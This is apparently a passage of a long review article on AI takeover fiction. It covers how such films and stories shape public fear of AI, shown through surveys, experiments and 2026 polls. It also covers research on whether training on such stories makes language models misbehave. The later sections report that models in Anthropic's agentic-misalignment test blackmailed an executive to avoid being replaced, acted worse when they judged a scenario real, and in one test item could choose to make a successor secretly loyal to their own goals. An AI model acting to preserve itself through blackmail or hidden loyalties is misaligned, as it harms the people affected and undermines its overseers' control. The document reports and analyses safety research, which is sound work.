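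*My response to AI 2027* (2025), a post on a personal blog, disputes one step in the scenario, the biological weapon that spreads quietly around the world. It argues that laboratories would catch the weapon if they sequenced viruses continuously, even if somebody released several diseases at once, and that the astonishing technical progress the scenario assumes by 2030 would make such defences cheap. This is a fair objection to the extinction, though by then the story's merged AI is largely running the world's governments and would presumably run the laboratories too. It doesn't apply to the takeover, which has already happened when the virus appears.

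### Films in the news in 2026

In September 2026, warnings from Anthropic's researchers reminded people of films. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the two routes to disaster that experts generally fear, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The American public radio network NPR covered the subject in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, an instalment of its film series.

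Scott Detrow, one of its presenters, said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years. He mentioned the growing use of AI in drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and wanted to tell people, "friends, we saw the movie." He did not think AI was anywhere near seizing nuclear missiles, but he could not believe that nobody in power was questioning where things were heading. He treats the film as a precedent, but the drones he had in mind are weapons that people aim at other people, so they fit Axios's first route rather than Skynet's.

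Geoff Brumfiel, an editor and correspondent on the network's science desk, used a different film more carefully. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot called Ava wins a young programmer's trust, uses it to escape, and leaves him locked in the building to die. Brumfiel said viewers realise in the last moments that they never knew what she was thinking. He compared this with a recent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which, by his account, some 1,200 AI agents worked together on a task in ways nobody had told them to. He took his evidence for the problem from the break-in and used the film only as an illustration.

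Two months earlier, ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) had included James Cameron's 2023 remark in a list of AI films: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." If he is right, *The Terminator* is a poor example of a self-preventing prophecy, even though few warnings have reached more people. Brin might blame the film rather than its audience. He admires cautionary tales, but the cover text for his own book on AI, included in *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?* (2026), accuses the people behind the AI boom of clinging to clichés from history or "cheap sci-fi".

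Brumfiel's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests another explanation. Everyone involved in making them knew it was a bad idea, he said, but feared that somebody else would make them first. He did not know what to make of the new warnings, and doubted that the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario "just yet".

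## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about the stories' effect

James Cameron thinks people ignored his warning about machines, while critics of his films think people took it too literally. Polls can show how many people have seen takeover films, how many worry about AI, and whether the two are correlated. To show that a film caused the worry, researchers have to randomly assign who watches it, and hardly anyone has done that.

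### How many people know the stories

In July 2019 the market research company Ipsos questioned 10,005 people in eight countries for a team based mostly at Google. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40 per cent had learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as from television reports (42 per cent) or social media (45 per cent). Only 13 per cent had learned about it by using a product that contained AI. The paper also cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

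Some people based their conclusions about AI on fiction. One American asked whether nobody else watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". But people can learn about AI from a film without believing the plot. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, 30 to 33 per cent of respondents in Australia, Canada, the United States and France expressed some kind of worry, compared with 14 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in Nigeria and 9 per cent in India. Hollywood films circulate in all of these countries, so the films alone can hardly explain the difference. The samples also differed, as the Indian one was young and 70 per cent male, and Indian panels have a reputation for giving the answers they think researchers want.

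In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked about the stories more directly. They turned each of the four hopes and four fears from Cave and Dihal's earlier survey of writing about AI into a one-sentence statement, put all eight to 1,078 British adults online, and weighted the answers to match the population. People said which ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation, then rated their feelings about each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and its likelihood on a similar scale. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

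| Idea in the statement | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Medicine lets people live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
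| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| People prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |

Only an easier life and a longer life excited more people than they worried. The researchers had meant the perfect friend as a hope, but it worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

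The statement about computers becoming more powerful than people represents the "uprising" fear, but it doesn't mention a revolt. It applies equally to Asimov's polite Machines and to Skynet, so it comes close to measuring fear of a machine takeover in general. Nearly half the sample was concerned about it, and about a fifth expected to feel its effects in their lifetime. People were even more concerned about losing jobs and human company to machines, which most takeover films are not about.

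It is hard to tell from this survey where the fear came from. When the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a sympathetic film about a robot boy, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say so few mentions cannot support a conclusion. More men than women had heard that computers might become more powerful than people (48 per cent against 39), and the researchers suggest this is because writers and studios long aimed science fiction at teenage boys. That is a reasonable guess, but boys and girls differ in many other habits that might also explain the gap.

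### Whether fans think differently

Many researchers who look for a link between viewing and belief start from cultivation theory, which the media scholar George Gerbner developed for television. He argued that heavy viewers absorb the patterns that most programmes share and slowly come to see the real world as television shows it. Later researchers applied the theory to separate genres, since a science fiction fan sees different patterns from someone who mostly watches crime dramas. If the theory holds for takeover fiction, heavy viewers should expect more trouble from machines than light viewers of the same age, education and politics.

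In February 2024, American researchers used the standard method to study two other technologies, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there). They asked 1,015 adults online how often they watched science fiction and how absorbed they became in it, then asked about the two technologies. They adjusted the results for age, religion, politics, education, income and total time spent watching films and television.

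In one survey, each step up in how often people watched science fiction was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for mind uploading on a five-point scale. Viewing had no direct link with support for terraforming, but people who became more absorbed in the stories supported it more. Science fiction often shows uploading as a nightmare, so these results are surprising if viewers simply absorb the mood of what they watch. Even a frightening story may make a technology easier to picture and therefore more attractive, or people who like strange technology may choose to watch science fiction. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, and it didn't ask about AI.

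The same difficulty affects a German study that did ask about machines as a threat. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, interviewed 13 students and then surveyed 433 people online about social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Respondents who knew of more fictional robots they saw as bad were more likely to expect real robots to threaten humans. The fiction may have made them afraid, but people who already distrust robots may also be quicker to see fictional ones as bad.

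The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who summarised their 2018 paper for the website Good Authority, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. They also asked about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to these weapons, but the pattern held only for the most devoted fans, who are a small part of the population.

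Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found no overall link between watching science fiction and opinions of AI. They surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn, asking both times whether they supported developing AI, funding it with public money, or banning it. Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying them once because researchers can account for each person's initial opinions and look only at what changed.

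In the first interview, the researchers also asked people what first came to mind about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13 per cent described things going badly wrong, such as machines taking over, mass surveillance or job losses. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to give an answer of this kind, but people who followed technology news were. People who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than those who didn't.

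The average hides two opposite patterns, though. Among people who regularly followed technology news, regular science fiction viewers ended up more favourable to AI than non-viewers (2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4). Among regular science fiction viewers, those who often discussed new technology with family, friends or colleagues ended up much less favourable than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65).

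The coefficients in the study make it possible to put the two patterns into one formula. If people score from 0 (hardly ever) to 3 (nearly every day) for following technology news and for talking about technology, then each step up in science fiction viewing changes later support for AI by about

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk.

Each step adds 0.20 for someone who follows the news every day and never discusses it, and takes away 0.25 for someone who discusses technology every day and never follows the news. For the average person in the study, who scored 1.60 for news and 1.15 for talk, each step adds about 0.01, or practically nothing.

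Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI was mostly positive at the time and led fans to treat the menacing machines as exaggerated. Friends talking about films may prefer the frightening ones because they make better conversation, but this is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversations. Both patterns are weak. Together with a third, which involved news and talk but not science fiction, they explained less than 1% of the differences in people's later opinions.

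The two studies can both be right, because a person can want the government to pay for AI research and still oppose a machine that decides whom to kill. Young and Carpenter asked about the use of AI that most resembles the films, and found a difference only among the keenest fans. Brewer and colleagues asked about AI as a whole, and in March 2020 few people would have thought first of weapons. Neither result supports the common belief that films have made the general public afraid of AI.

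### What happens when researchers choose the film

Young and Carpenter also ran an experiment within their survey. They asked half the sample about films before asking about weapons, and the other half afterwards. Asking about films first was meant to remind people of science fiction. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample, although asking about films first did strengthen the opposition of heavy science fiction viewers. Few people gave science fiction as a reason when they explained in their own words why they opposed the weapons.

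A reminder is much weaker than a film, and the people in the sample had seen the films years before. Brewer and colleagues describe a more vivid test, which some of them published in 2021. Participants saw pictures of either friendly helper robots or menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. They also read a description of AI as either a source of progress or something that could get out of control. Support for AI was highest among those who got the friendly pictures with the hopeful text, and lowest among those who got the menacing pictures with the worrying text. The menacing combination is similar to a warning about AI illustrated with the Terminator's face. But a picture from a film leaves out the story, so the experiment can't show what effect watching the film would have.

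In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two 2012 comedies in full. One group saw *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The films have almost the same length and audience rating, and the students found them equally absorbing, but only the first has a robot. Straight after the film, and again online about 16 days later, the students answered questions about robots that help elderly people.

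The film with the robot gave students a much clearer idea of what such robots could do. On a five-point scale, their answers were one point higher than the other group's, and still 0.97 points higher after 16 days. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, and either could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted better with their own lives, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The random choice of film tests only whether a film gave students a clearer idea of the robots. The other two links are correlations between the students' answers, so a third factor, such as a general liking for gadgets, could explain them. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can put some people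 off, which might cancel out the gain.

The experiment had only 56 participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The margin of error on the first figure runs from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. *Robot and Frank* is also nearly the opposite of a takeover story, and the researchers acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology might have produced more negative results. The most useful finding is that one film can shape people's idea of a machine for at least two weeks without changing what they want to do about it.

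Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments on frightening headlines did raise people's estimates of the harm AI could do, but headlines, unlike films, are presented as fact.

### How people use the films when they think aloud

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked more closely at how people use films to think about AI. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for 30 to 60 minutes each. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers interviewed 30 of the students before ChatGPT appeared, between October 2021 and April 2022, and the other 30 afterwards, between October 2024 and February 2025.

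Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with robots and AI, and a very good one, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most surveys mix up these two questions, even though a person can describe a robot war in detail and be sure it will never happen.

Students easily described bad futures, such as civil wars between humans and robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of them just named a film and expected the interviewer to understand. Asked for a very bad future, one said, "Like the Matrix!" Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better health care or for robots that would do the washing-up, and one described a house where everything worked like a robot vacuum cleaner. Only a few could name a film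 with a hopeful future, and their examples included *Star Wars* and *Her*.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". They think people want a better future with AI but have few stories to help them imagine one. They worry that people who can describe only disasters in detail will find it hard to discuss what they want from the technology.

Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of them brought it up anyway. Students who avoided the genre had picked up the plots from jokes and conversations, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

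But hardly any of them treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was completely unrealistic. Nearly all the rest thought it contained some truth that film-makers had exaggerated to hold an audience. They usually placed the disasters one or two centuries away. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more hopeful about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter's study is much closer to the complaint that films make people too calm than to the complaint that they terrify people. They point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, and that a threat two hundred years away gives nobody a reason to act now. When asked about a bad future, students were more likely to mention a machine uprising than biased software or false information, especially in the first round.

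In the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs. They relied less on films to describe what they expected and talked more about jobs, misinformation and unfair decisions. Some said using the programs had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable because a machine could already talk so well. The two rounds involved different people, which may explain some of the change.

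The interviews cannot show that films caused the imagination gap. Disasters may be easier to describe even without Hollywood because, as one student pointed out, they have a plot and comfort doesn't. Sixty students in one capital city are also a poor guide to older people or people who never went to university. The method also encourages talk of films. Fiction was mentioned by about 2 per cent of British people who described AI in their own words, 11 per cent of Americans when Brewer and colleagues asked for their first thought, and 83 per cent of the Budapest students during a long conversation about the distant future. Most people apparently remember the films but need a reason to mention them.

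### The polls of 2026

Fear of AI is now common, whatever its source. A British Science Association survey, reported in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), found that 36 per cent of the British public in March 2016 thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and it is easier to be "concerned" about a possible threat than to believe in one, so the figures don't show that fear has doubled.

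A poll for Politico gives a better idea of how strongly people believe in the danger. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, so 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. Nearly half wanted to pause the development of AI, and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

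CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked 2,051 adults similar questions a few days later. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to do harm (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, drew the same conclusion from his university's poll. If people got their fear mainly from *The Terminator*, they would probably worry more about the machine than about the people using it.

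The main difficulty in interpreting these polls is that fear of a machine takeover can come from sources other than fiction. For most of the time since 1984, someone with that fear had probably got the idea from fiction, directly or through other people. By September 2026, people who build AI were also giving the warning. Politico's poll took place while the Anthropic researchers' warnings were in the headlines, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the result as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Respondents who said AI might destroy humanity could have been thinking of Skynet, Anthropic or both.

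In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups grew up with the same films, and *The Terminator* was already 39 years old in 2023, so the films cannot by themselves explain why only liberals became more afraid. Politics, news and experience of AI are more likely explanations, though the films may still have helped by making the new warnings easier to picture.

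People's choice of news sources doesn't explain much about how they see AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked a national panel of Americans how far they trusted scientists in different fields. Political views and media habits together accounted for 49 per cent of the differences in how people saw climate scientists, but only about 7 per cent for AI scientists in February 2025. Respondents gave AI scientists their lowest marks on avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers measured use of news and social media, not films, and they call for studies that can show whether media exposure causes these opinions.

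### The study that is missing

The best model for such a study is *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), which reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, a neighbouring genre. Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. They did not make people trust the political system less or feel more powerless, although most observers had assumed they would. The experiments were not about AI, but they are a good reason to test the effects of takeover stories instead of guessing from their plots.

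An experiment on takeover fiction would need four randomly assigned groups. One would watch *The Terminator* or a similar film, one would read a warning from an AI researcher, one would do both, and one would watch an equally exciting film without intelligent machines. Afterwards, and again some months later, everyone would estimate how likely people are to lose control to machines and how soon, and say what they want governments to do. If the film raised the estimates without the warning, fiction would be a cause of the fear. If it did so only in combination with the warning, fiction would amplify the fear. The film might also lower the estimates, as it seems to have done for a few of the students in Budapest.

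The experiment would have to be far larger than the one with *Robot and Frank*. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary) takes nearly 400 people in each of two groups. Checking whether the film changes the warning's effect by that much takes about four times as many people in total, or a little over 3,000. That would be expensive but possible, since Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was larger.

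Even this would measure the effect of one more film on people who have already seen several. Cultivation theory is about decades of viewing, and researchers cannot assign children at random to grow up with or without the *Terminator* films. They would have to find places where the films arrived years late for reasons unrelated to what people there thought of machines, and compare those who grew up before and after. The effect of the same stories on AI models is easier to study, because researchers can choose what a model is trained on from the beginning.

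## Whether takeover stories affect the AI models trained on them

Companies train AI models on text that includes a great deal of science fiction. On 8 May 2026 Anthropic claimed that such text had made some of its models behave like fictional machines. In a test the year before, versions of its AI model Claude had blackmailed an invented executive to avoid being shut down. According to Euronews (2026), the company believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...".

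That phrase covers essays by people who warn about AI as well as fiction. Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, then added "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). Reporters mostly took the claim to be about novels and films, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

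### How a story could influence a model

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text, a stage developers call pretraining. To predict well, the model has to pick up how different kinds of characters usually behave. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet's operators try to switch it off and it fights back. If many stories follow this pattern, a model trained on them will tend to continue a new story about a threatened computer in the same way.

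Developers then train the model further to answer questions as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. The assistant is also a kind of character, and developers describe it as an AI, so what the model learned about AIs may carry over to it. Post-training covers only some situations. In unfamiliar ones, the model may fall back on how an AI would behave in the text it was first trained on.

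On this account, the model need not fear being switched off, just as an actor playing HAL need not. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) points out that a blackmail letter does the same damage whether it comes from a real wish to survive or a perfect imitation of one.

### The blackmail test

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handles email for an invented company. In the main version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global strategy and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares the new aims. Alex also learns that Kyle is having an affair.

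The researchers ruled out harmless alternatives through emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. But the instructions did not tell the model to threaten anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

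The models behaved well when Alex faced no threat and its goals did not conflict with the company's plans. Either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement was enough to make some of them misbehave, and these two results point to different explanations. Models that blackmailed Kyle often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from serving American interests. This is instrumental convergence, which a machine could work out without having read any science fiction. In the version with only the threat, however, the researchers gave the model no special goal, and the replacement was a better system with the same priorities. A more natural explanation there is that the models were imitating fictional machines that want to survive.

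Neither explanation accounts for the differences between models. With the same prompt, GPT-4o blackmailed Kyle in 15 per cent of runs, Qwen3-235B in 9 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. These models were presumably trained on much the same internet text as the others, so stories about evil machines can't be enough to cause the blackmail. Differences in post-training probably matter, and a model's ability to identify the opportunity may too.

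In another version, the researchers told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. This is hard to explain if the model knows it is only telling a story, but it fits the idea that the model is playing a character, because characters take the events around them as real.

### Training on stories about good machines

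Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes of the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They attributed the blackmail largely to the gaps. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, while Alex acts alone with an email account.

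Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, gives one reason for this conclusion. The company ran a small version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. If post-training had caused the problem, the rate should have risen.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story. They changed the AI's name in a similar scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour mainly to the Claude character. They write that the model "most likely learned" its idea of other characters from science fiction, but the experiment does not show whether the source was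 science fiction, news or essays. Blackmail over an affair is also a much more common plot in stories about people than in stories about machines.

They then tried to change the model's expectations with new fiction. An AI model wrote stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them (a token is a word or part of one) significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests.

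A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters with what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration explains their reasoning. Many of the stories depict ordinary conversations with users. Adding them to other training documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

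Other methods worked at least as well as the stories. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to 3 per cent when the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma, did about as well as the best of this training. Explaining why an action is right seems to help whether or not the explanation is part of a story. The researchers are unsure what makes the stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

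Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This result cannot be credited to fiction alone, because the company changed several parts of its training. It had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those it had trained on.

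These experiments show that stories about good machines can make a model behave better, but not that stories about bad machines made it behave worse, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause of the problem. To test Anthropic's explanation, researchers would have to change a model's pretraining data.

### Building models from different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had done something similar a few months earlier in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The models were small by current standards, which made it practical to train several versions. Each version was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in a second stage.

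The researchers trained one version on ordinary text. For another, they used lists of words to remove most discussion of AI, along with evil machines such as HAL 9000, replacing 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents. They trained two more versions on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra material about AIs facing difficult choices. The AIs behave badly in the material for one version and well in the material for the other. Other AI models wrote this material as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

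The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them "misaligned", meaning that it serves the AI at the expense of what its makers want. One question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model has to choose between making the new system loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The questions came in two sets, one drawn from articles and similar sources and the other from textbooks. The extra material covered only the situations in the first set.

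| What the model read | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give misaligned answers half the time, so the ordinary model was only slightly better than chance. The extra bad examples raised its rate of misaligned answers to about 50 per cent, but made no difference on the textbook questions. When the researchers added the same kind of material only at the very end of pretraining, the rate on the article questions rose to 74 per cent.

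The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed factual discussion as well as fiction, and the extra material contained both, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of science fiction. That would require a model trained on everything except the novels and film plots.

Post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them. The researchers gave all four models identical post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then gave misaligned answers to 34 per cent of the article questions, compared with 21 per cent for the model trained on extra bad examples and 9 per cent for the one trained on text about good AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, a model could even benefit from early training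 on *The Terminator*, provided that its developers deal with the effects afterwards. The models trained on the bad examples late were still worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

Tice and colleagues also tested fiction by itself, and both collections they made had far less effect than the mixed documents. For the first, they rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The second contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented identity. The researchers offer several possible reasons. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and a small model may not be able to apply a story about a loyal companion to a question about deceiving its developers. The mixed documents also described situations very close to those in the questions.

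Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because its models were larger or because the stories explained the AI's reasoning. Both results count against a simple version of the claim, that a model copies any robot it reads about. If training on a whole novel about a good machine has little effect, training on one about a bad machine may also have little effect.

Researchers also disagree about how long such effects last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further training, but that training was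 aimed at preventing harm. The pretraining experiments used far more text than either of these studies, which may be why their effects lasted.

### Whether writers are to blame

The loudest objection to Anthropic's claim is about responsibility. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes writes that the job of such a company is to build technology that avoids this kind of trap, and asks why Anthropic does not take responsibility for the model's behaviour "rather than simply blaming the sum output of humankind".

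This is a fair criticism of the social media post, though even there Anthropic admitted that its post-training "wasn't making it better". It applies less to the technical account, which attributes the failure largely to gaps in the company's safety training. The two explanations are compatible. The model may have learned the behaviour from stories, but Anthropic chose the text it was trained on, how to train it afterwards and which situations to leave out.

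Some people go further and ask writers to stop describing dangerous machines. The AI Futures Project had heard this about its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The response argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining and that its share will grow. It gives the example of Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the assistant its makers wanted and very little like a fictional robot. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on invented documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks went on to cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

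Claude 4 is a mixed example because Opus 4 also blackmailed Kyle in nearly every run of the test. A commenter on the post objected that a model may fall back on characters from its training text when it meets something far outside its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues give the same explanation. AI Futures Project is right about ordinary conversations, where post-training is thorough, but the danger in takeover stories comes from unusual situations, such as when a machine learns that people plan to switch it off.

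Their practical argument is stronger. One more story adds very little to a model's training data, and its warning may be useful to people. The AI Futures Project compares relying on writers' silence to locking yourself in a self-driving car that picks its destination from everything ever written, and then begging people not to mention Death Valley. If such stories do turn out to matter, AI companies can leave them out of the training data or add examples of AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing the discussion of AI, and that adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.
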